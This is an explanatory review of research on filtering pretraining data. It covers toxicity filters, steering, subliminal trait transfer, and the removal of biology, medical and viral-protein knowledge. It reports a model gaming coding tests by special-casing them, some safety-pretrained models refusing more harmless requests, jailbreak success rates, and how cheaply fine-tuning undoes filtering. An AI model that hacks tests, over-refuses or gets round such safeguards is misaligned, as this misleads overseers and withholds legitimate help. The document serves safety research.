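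If 50 polite replies to neutral customers teach the model as much about handling abusive ones as a single calm reply to abuse, the 990 neutral exchanges count as about 20 calm replies. Filtering then lowers the chance of a rude reply to 29 percent and rewriting lowers it to 24, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 points to 5. When enough carries over from the neutral exchanges, the lack of calm replies to abuse makes little difference.

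Meng and colleagues warn that toxic prompts are out of distribution after filtering, meaning unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. They are in effect assuming that the carry-over is small. The RealToxicityPrompts results of Gehman and colleagues support that assumption less than they appear to. Further training on non-toxic text helped GPT-2 less after toxic openings than after harmless ones, but most of that difference comes from giving the model 25 attempts at each prompt. If toxic samples are spread evenly across prompts, their figures imply that the share of toxic samples fell from 8.1 to 3.5 percent after toxic openings (a 57 percent reduction) and from 2.6 to 1.0 percent after harmless ones (a 60 percent reduction).

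The conversion is crude, because some prompts invite abuse far more than others, and a toxic sentence from a web page differs from an insult aimed at an assistant. Even so, much of the politeness seems to have carried over. But after the clean training, the model was still about three times as likely to write something toxic after a toxic opening as after a harmless one, about the same ratio as before.

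### Recognizing toxicity and avoiding it

Abusive text also teaches a model what abuse looks like. Meng and colleagues argue that a model has to recognize toxic elements to avoid producing them, in which case a filter that removes abuse would defeat its purpose. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the largest early test of this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a version of C4 or of the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. For some versions, they removed documents that scored above a toxicity threshold on the Perspective API, with thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. For one version, they used an inverse filter that removed the *least* toxic documents. Their C4 did not use the original's word-list filter, so it contained more toxic text to begin with.

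To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and scored it on new ones. The tests included ToxiGen and DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers. To measure general ability, they fine-tuned the models on one question-answering dataset and tested them on about 30 others. The table shows some of the results for C4. The last column is the average percentage change from the unfiltered model.

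| Filter | Data kept | Recognition, ToxiGen | Recognition, DynaHate round 4 | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic removed) | 92% | 91.4 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 49.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 41.8 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 91.3 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 41.9 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | 90.6 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 40.3 | −0.7 |
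| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 34.8 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 90.5 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 30.0 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 90.2 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 19.8 | −2.7 |

Stricter filtering made the models less toxic but generally worse at recognizing toxicity. The model with the inverse filter was the best at recognizing toxicity on every test and was also among the most toxic. The model that was worst at recognizing hate speech also wrote the least of it. These results go against the idea that a model has to recognize abuse to avoid it, at least for a model that has had no further training to make it polite.

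The losses in recognition are mostly small. Longpre and colleagues trained each configuration once, and they report two sets of scores for an unfiltered C4 model that differ by as much as 1.9 points on the same test. Most of the differences between neighbouring thresholds are smaller than that. The exception is a drop of 8.6 points on DynaHate at the strictest threshold, but the drop was only 2.8 points when they applied the same threshold to the Pile. They fine-tuned every model on labelled abuse before the test, which probably hides part of the damage by teaching the models some of what the filter removed. A developer who wants a moderation model would do this fine-tuning anyway.

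Question answering got worse in most domains. At a threshold of 0.3, scores fell by 4.4 percent on web and news questions and by 3.8 percent on questions about Wikipedia articles, but by only 0.3 percent on academic ones. Longpre and colleagues concede that having less data might explain this, but quantity can't be the only cause, because a quality filter that removed 54 percent of C4 raised the average by 0.7 percent. They also found that documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile, and that a quality classifier rated them higher than documents with low scores, with books accounting for much of this.

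They didn't train a model on randomly reduced data for comparison, but Trhlik and colleagues did, using a small corpus in which 3.39 percent of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences hurt the model's performance slightly, and deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt it just as much. Only deleting the toxic sentences produced the full drop in the model's bias. In that experiment, the model's general ability did not depend on the toxic sentences in particular, though with so little text, any deletion is likely to reduce performance somewhat.

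Longpre and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text over clean output during pretraining, because other methods can curb toxic output later. They did not test whether a model pretrained on more toxic text responds at least as well to those methods, as their advice assumes.

### Entangled features

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, predicted that a model pretrained on some toxic text would respond better to later attempts to make it less toxic. They start from earlier findings that training after pretraining bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. If the ability will remain anyway, they reason, it is better for the model to have a clear internal representation of toxicity, which a developer can find and suppress.

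While a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving along the direction makes the property stronger or weaker. Such a property is called a feature. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and changing one feature disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, then

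$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Opposite directions also count as fully entangled, since a model that can't express one without suppressing the other hasn't separated them. With an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units along one direction moves them 8 units along another.

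Some overlap is unavoidable. When $N$ features share $M$ dimensions and $N$ is larger than $M$, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more. Three features in a plane give a minimum of 0.5, which they reach when the lines they lie on are 60 degrees apart. But the overlap needn't be shared out equally. One feature can have a dimension almost to itself while the other two crowd together, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the amount of training data decides which feature gets the room.

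They first tested this on a small scale. They generated sequences from three simple random processes with four symbols each, which gave 12 features, and trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) whose activations had only four dimensions. For 12 features in four dimensions, the formula gives a minimum overlap of 0.43. They made one process rarer in the data than the other two, varied how much rarer, and trained ten models at each setting. When the rare process had its smallest share of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward about 0.8, the level of the other features.

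By analogy, a model trained on very little abusive text would represent toxicity with a direction shared by more common, unrelated concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too, and adding toxic text to the training data would reduce that damage.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the full experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of moderation. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in 5-point steps, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each step. Because every model got the same amount of clean text from C4, none could do worse for having lost some of it. In most filtering studies, that loss makes it hard to separate the effect of quantity from the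 effect of the mix.

General ability barely changed with the share of 4chan in the training data. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 51 or 52 percent at every share. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2 percent with no 4chan, 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan, and 31.4 percent with more. Guessing gets 25 percent, so these scores are not far above chance and the differences between them mean little.

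Li and colleagues also examined how the models represent toxicity internally. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the head's activations whether a ToxiGen statement is toxic. Probes on the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data were more accurate on average than those on the clean model, by about one percentage point (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The more useful change was that the model trained with 4chan had more heads with very accurate probes. Among the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model, about 11 were toxic with 4chan and 6 without.

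Probe accuracy measures how well a model separates toxic from non-toxic text. The theory is about how far the toxicity direction overlaps with other directions, which probe accuracy doesn't measure and which Li and colleagues measured only in the toy model. The better test is to observe the effect of changing the model's activations along the toxicity direction.

They did that by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it writes. They steered the 30 best heads away from toxicity at three strengths, had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and used the Perspective API to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. They also measured cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text to see how steering affected the model's general ability.

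| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
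| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic, scoring 49.50 on ToxiGen prompts while the clean model scored 41.40. Weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one, lowering their scores to 16.25 and 36.30, and added 0.03 to the loss of each. Asking the models to be respectful also reversed the order, lowering the 4chan model's score to 29.07 and the clean model's to 32.12.

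The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. Strong steering raised the loss of the 4chan model by 0.61 (an 84 percent increase in perplexity) and that of the clean model by 0.28 (32 percent). If training on 4chan had made toxicity less entangled with everything else, one would expect steering to raise the 4chan model's loss less, not more, although the same nominal strength may amount to a larger change in one model than in the other. A fairer comparison is between settings with a similar loss, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, 8.19 against 19.82, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, 14.28 against 13.33. The probes had been trained on ToxiGen statements, which may be why the 4chan model kept its advantage on that benchmark.

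With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data in training rose to 10 percent. Beyond that, toxicity increased again but stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan data.

Developers rarely steer their models this way, so the results for ordinary methods of later training are more relevant to them. With supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers, including 4chan data reduced toxicity only slightly, from 39.27 on ToxiGen for the clean model to 37.62 for the one with 10 percent 4chan. The reduction was much larger with DPO, a form of preference optimization that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10 percent 4chan scored 27.45 and 13.02, with almost the same loss (2.73 against 2.71). ToxiGen toxicity was lowest at 15 percent 4chan, at 26.88, and both scores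 went back up at 20 percent.

The DPO result is the best evidence in the paper because it does not depend on a tradeoff against the loss. It also fits the complaint about unused negative examples. Supervised fine-tuning imitates good answers, while DPO contrasts them with bad ones, and only DPO worked much better on a model that had learned what bad text looks like. However, the experiment can't establish that this contrast explains the difference, because the two methods also used different data.

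Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches automatically for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time on the clean model and 82 percent on the one trained with 10 percent 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 percent. The test used 200 prompts, so the difference between the two steered models could be chance.

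### How far the result reaches

Li and colleagues say they give a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data out of pretraining. That claim is much too strong for one model of a billion parameters trained on some 20 billion tokens. Developers now train far larger models on a thousand times as much data, and an unfiltered web corpus of that size contains an enormous amount of abuse. A larger model also has more dimensions, so a rare concept might get a clear direction of its own without extra examples. If the effect depends on the absolute number of toxic examples being small, it could disappear at scale.

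The choice of 4chan also matters because the forum has its own vocabulary, formatting and obsessions. A model might learn a direction for "sounds like 4chan" that separates toxic from non-toxic statements well. Steering away from one forum's style is presumably easier than steering away from abuse scattered through news comments, novels and private messages. An experiment with several toxic sources could distinguish a direction for toxicity from one for 4chan's style, but Li and colleagues used only one source.

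Adding 4chan data also differs from leaving a dataset unfiltered. In the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, about 24 percent of the documents scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but text that scores just above 0.5 is much milder than 4chan. The 4chan experiment doesn't show how much of this milder text a model would need for the same benefit. Only about 5 percent of the documents scored above 0.9, so a developer who removes only those documents keeps most of the milder text.

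Outsiders can't turn off the steering if a company serves the model from its own computers, but if the company releases the weights, anyone can turn it off and get back the model that scored 49.50.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale since. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a similar method, with linear probes that separate safe from harmful text in models of 1.7 billion parameters, but it varies the timing of safety-focused training data instead of the share of toxic text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI shapes a model's own behaviour, supports the view that some toxic content in pretraining is useful. One of its models was trained on data with text about AI filtered out, so it had seen almost nothing about how an AI acts when the stakes are high. Another was trained with added stories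 in which an AI often considers a harmful action and then decides against it. Like the calm reply to the abusive customer, these stories show the situation together with the right response, while the filter removes both.

Developers can supply such examples without leaving the abuse in. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite harmful ones to explain the harm. For example, a page offering a picture postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They also turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. In the customer-service example, the equivalent is to keep the 10 hostile prompts and replace the 9 bad replies with new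 ones.

These changes, together with filtering and special tags on harmful passages, cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. The model lost nothing on standard benchmarks, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Because the result is for all the methods combined, we can't tell from it how much the rewritten text and the refusals contributed. Rewriting also introduces the habits of the model that does it. When Trhlik and colleagues had a large model reword the toxic sentences in their corpus instead of deleting them, performance rose slightly but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its biases into the text.

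### Traits that pass an accurate filter

A model can also pick up an unwanted attribute from individually harmless examples, which a better oracle would not catch. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on pictures that a classifier had judged safe, and they still produced some unsafe pictures. Only 1.0 percent of the 7.85 million images the classifier admitted looked unsafe to a majority of the study's judges, so its mistakes probably don't explain the result. Admitting an image only if all four judges called it safe did not eliminate the problem either. Most likely, the model combines harmless elements into something harmful. Further training on exclusively safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output in every version. Language models can presumably do something similar, since most insults consist of words that are harmless on their own.

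Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains and repeats the procedure. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, is fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" much more often than before. No oracle that reads the lists for content could flag them, because they contain nothing about cats.

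The best clue to the mechanism comes from the digits on which the teacher and student would have differed. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when these digits were hidden from the training objective. The instruction about cats slightly changes how likely the teacher is to pick each number, and a student that starts from the same parameters can match those changes most easily by moving toward the same internal state, including the preference for cats. This is another case of entanglement, here between cats and digits rather than between toxicity and some common concept.

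How worrying this effect is depends on how robust it is, and Nief and colleagues found it fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A Qwen model named the wolf 8.9 percent of the time before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, it did so 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 19.9 percent with one that called it ChatGPT and 12.9 percent with none. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what method that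 service uses.

The effect also occurs with ordinary sentences, not just numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and strict checks ensured that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when their content contradicted the preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. The trait therefore seems to be transmitted through the choice of words, regardless of the sentences' meaning.

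This affects developers who train on text written by a related model, which is now common, much more than those who train on web pages. Evidence for transfer between different families of models is mixed. Where reading the data fails, developers may succeed by tracking which model wrote it and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing countermeasures require the developer to know which trait to look for. Methods that learn from negative examples would miss these traits too, because an oracle that cannot flag an example for deletion cannot label it as negative.

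In another case, the labels were correct, but the problem was what they covered. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that required a special case. The model hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, selected ones that didn't hack, and checked them with a language model and by hand. The manual check found two or three hacks that the language model had missed, leaving 146 honest solutions. The researchers then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining data.

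On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original, while a copy trained on honest solutions with the instruction left in place hacked less often. The difference comes from the reasoning the model writes before its answer. In half of the honest solutions, this reasoning mentioned the tests, and in 32 percent the model said it intended to pass them. One task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test, then wrote the function correctly. With the instruction in place, this example shows the model resisting pressure to cheat, much like the one calm reply to an abusive customer, but without the instruction it shows the model thinking about cheating when nobody has asked it to.

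Some of the effect could be subliminal, since the same model wrote the data and learned from it. To check, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before this training. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, so the visible reasoning must account for at least part of the result.

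Azarbal and colleagues say this is almost certainly not why the leading models hack today, and they tested only one kind of coding task. An oracle that read the reasoning as well as the final program could have flagged many of the 146 solutions, so the labels were "perfect" only for the programs, not for the reasoning the model was also trained on. Several readers of the post suggested training on the programs alone. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. If hacking still rose, the programs themselves would have to carry the trait, as the lists of numbers did.

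## Filtering out a field of knowledge, by document and by token

Filters work much better on a subject than on a tone of voice. Since 2025, several groups have removed a field of knowledge from a pretraining corpus and found almost no damage to the rest of what the model learned. Their experiments are the best evidence against the claim that filtering degrades performance, and they also help show when it does.

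### Biology relevant to weapons

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model with a knowledge of ordinary biology but not the specialist knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. They measured the specialist knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology, viral vectors and bioterrorism. The correct answers are harmless in themselves, but a model that gives them is more likely to have dangerous knowledge too.

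Their filter starts with a list of key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on these topics. Any document containing at least two of the terms goes to ModernBERT, a classifier they trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish the dangerous material from general biology and other material. The crude but fast term check cleared 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents, so the classifier only had to process the rest. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model.

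They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For most of the training they preferred to delete too much, so they ignored the classifier and removed every document that the list had flagged, 8.42 percent of the total. One model got a gentler filter for the last 50 billion tokens, which kept flagged documents if the classifier judged them harmless. All the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so they saw a little of the remaining text twice. For the model with the gentler filter, the researchers also replaced the deleted documents with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in its data about the same.

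Measuring a model's ignorance of biology was hard because a model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, while random guessing scores 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a stricter test of 1,076 questions, in which they never show the model the options together and instead compare the probability it gives to each answer separately.

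On the stricter test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking lowered those scores slightly more. Circuit breaking scrambles a finished model's internal activations on dangerous text. It also stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering can't do.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models on the 53 MMLU subjects least related to the filtered material, high-school and college biology, two tests of common sense, and LAMBADA, and none of these scores got noticeably worse. DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter, by contrast, had lowered its model's LAMBADA score by 15 points. The comparison slightly favors the biology filter, because the toxicity filter deleted 78 percent of the corpus and the biology filter deleted about 8 percent. But the novels that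 LAMBADA draws on contain very little virology, so a biology filter would probably keep such text even at a strict setting.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to use the documents they had removed. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous texts with false facts, once subtly and once blatantly, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. Adding the rewritten texts worked no better than filtering alone. Scores on the biothreat questions often went up, perhaps because text that sounded like biology made the models better at guessing. The experiment doesn't test methods that push a model away from the original documents, but it suggests that a knowledge filter loses less by discarding its negative examples than a toxicity filter does.

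Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) first compared six kinds of oracle, from simple name matching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag. Sonnet was the most accurate on their test documents. Running it on a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that was nearly as accurate.

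They then pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered and one on filtered data. Because they drew the filtered documents from a larger pool, both models in a pair had the same number of training examples, so a lack of data can't explain any difference between them. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, each with an uncertainty of 0.4. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction, which is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappeared:

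$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Accuracy on harmless chemistry and biology questions did not fall significantly, nor did performance on MMLU, code or prose. Math results were noisy, going up at some thresholds and down at others.

This is weaker evidence than the 6.9-billion-parameter models provide. Even the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The filtered model kept two thirds of that advantage, some of which may be the kind of test-taking skill that O'Brien and colleagues excluded from their version of the benchmark. The result still supports their main finding, that a developer can remove some of a model's knowledge of a subject without measurably harming its performance elsewhere.

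### Labelling single tokens

GPT-2 learned some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents. The French came from scraps inside the English text, such as a quoted saying. A document filter handles such scraps badly because it can only keep or delete a whole document. If a 1,000-token news report about a war has 60 tokens about an outbreak of disease, a filter against medicine must either delete the 940 harmless tokens too or keep the 60 medical ones.

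Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* avoids this choice by filtering the 60 tokens and keeping the others. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for those skills. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the neighbouring field that the filtering was most likely to damage.

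Filtering by token requires labels for individual tokens, which hardly anyone writes by hand. The researchers got them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which activate on one recognizable theme. They took an existing autoencoder for Google's model Gemma 2 9B and had Claude models describe each feature and decide which descriptions were medical. About 600 medical features remained after they discarded those whose descriptions fit poorly. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features activated on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. Requiring two makes it less likely that a single badly described feature causes a mistake.

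The medical label then spreads to any token that is next to a medical one and activates at least one of the 600 features, even weakly. This step repeats until no more tokens are labeled. In the phrase "insert the catheter", the features might respond strongly only to "catheter", but the repeated step is meant to label all three words.

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire corpus would take far too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore used the autoencoder on a sample and trained a classifier that needs much less compute on 8.2 million of the sample's labelled tokens. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security may only become clear later in the sentence. They built it from two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, and trained a linear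 classifier on their combined activations. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text. A larger general-purpose model from the ModernBERT family, which O'Brien and colleagues had used for documents, reached 0.812.

### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. One is loss masking, which lets the model read the flagged tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. For a document $x$, training maximizes

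$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the classifier flags } x_j \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting every $m_j$ in a flagged document to zero turns this back into a document filter. The other method, removal, also sets $m_j$ to zero for each flagged token, but replaces the token with a placeholder so that the model can't use it as context either.

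If a filter flags "inserted a catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted a catheter and went to lunch", loss masking still lets the model read the whole sentence and learn to predict "and went to lunch" from the words before it. Removal replaces the flagged words with placeholders, so the model has to predict the same ending from "The nurse" and the placeholders. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may learn something about catheters from the words that tend to follow mentions of them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

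Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters by training models with 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds, which flagged between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, models trained with the token filter had a lower loss on biology than those trained with the document filter. The document classifier was more accurate at its own task, with an F1 score of 0.941, but it made the worse filter because even a correct decision about a whole document removes harmless text or lets medical text through.

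They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage as a compute slowdown, $C/C'$, where $C$ is the compute used to train a filtered model and $C'$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

These figures are easier to picture as model sizes. When developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size. A slowdown of 30 then means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the experiment, so that figure apparently comes from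 extending the trend line below the data. It shows that removal harms the prediction of medical text far more than document filtering does, but the exact number is unreliable.

Loss on medical text may also exaggerate the filter's effect, since the filter acts directly on the model's training to predict those tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on MMLU's non-medical science and humanities subjects, though the token-filtered models were slightly worse at biology.

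Token filtering damaged the models' free-form answers to common health questions more than document filtering did. Claude Sonnet 4 judged answers from the token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as those from the unfiltered model. One of the filtered models called bone cysts a type of bacteria. The filtered models did not do much worse on ordinary instructions unrelated to medicine.

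Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, because extra compute improved an unfiltered model's knowledge of medicine much more than a filtered model's. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples the classifier misses. A model that is very good at biology might also work out some medicine from it. The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether the trend would reverse.

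### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A developer who removes a subject from the training data will usually still want the model to politely refuse questions about it instead of making up an answer. Filtering might make this harder, since the toxicity experiments of Longpre and colleagues and of Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on fewer examples of an attribute is worse at recognizing it and harder to control.

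Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. They then tried the models on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model barely distinguished the two kinds of request, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

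Their explanation is that refusal training is easy for a filtered model because the model only has to recognize whether it has seen this kind of text before. A word like "leishmaniasis" is almost new to a model trained on data with medicine filtered out. Abuse is different because it mostly consists of familiar words. A model trained only on polite text has seen "you", "are" and "animal" many times, and it has to recognize that the combination is an insult. It can't do that by checking for unfamiliar tokens, so the result for medicine does not contradict the results for toxicity.

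Rathi and Radford found further support for this explanation by training probes on the models' activations. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly worse at telling medical from non-medical tokens than probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But they did poorly at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The filtered models seem to represent all medical text as similarly unfamiliar. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but it would be much harder to make it refuse only those on infectious disease.

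The same idea may explain why document filtering did so badly. It leaves many medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else, so the model learns some medicine, but not enough to recognize the subject by content, as the unfiltered model can. Medical words are also more familiar to it than they are after token removal, so they don't stand out. Loss masking, too, leaves medical words in the model's input, which could be why it led to fewer refusals than removal did. Rathi and Radford didn't test this explanation directly.

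### Viral proteins

The most precise version of the experiment uses proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters in these strings, and researchers use it for tasks such as predicting how a mutation would change a protein's function. Developers usually release these models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data so that the model won't help anyone design a dangerous virus.

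In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard for the UK's AI Security Institute with several outside partners. They trained models of the widely used ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The database they used records each protein's source organism, so they could find the viral proteins without training a classifier. Their broadest filter removed the viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, which together made up 4.8 percent of the entries. They trained every model for the same number of steps.

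Filtering barely affected performance on non-viral proteins, changing the loss by at most 0.008 at any model size. It raised the loss on viral proteins at every size, and by more in the larger models. The difference was just as clear in predictions of the effects of mutations, scored by the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements. Without filtering, going from the smallest to the largest model raised that correlation by 0.196 on viral proteins. When training left out all viral proteins, the gain was only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the gain was 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

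The damage was uneven, though. In the largest of these models, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the lost ability to fill in viral sequences. Predictions for mutations in the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and filtering generally did more damage on families the unfiltered model had handled well. A filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned, so a small drop on a dangerous virus may mean that the unfiltered model did poorly on that virus too.

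Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, which restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a chip commonly used for AI training, and cost 47 to 79 dollars. The cost rises with the size of the model and may become an obstacle for much larger ones. An attacker would also need the missing data, which is easy to get in this case because protein sequences are mostly public. Cheaper attacks may exist.

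The price is similar for a language model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the strongest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars, provided the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to use it. Filtering is still much harder to undo than most safeguards added after pretraining, which can fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. But the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing a model's weights. Filtering is a weak justification on its own when an attacker can reverse it for less than 100 dollars.

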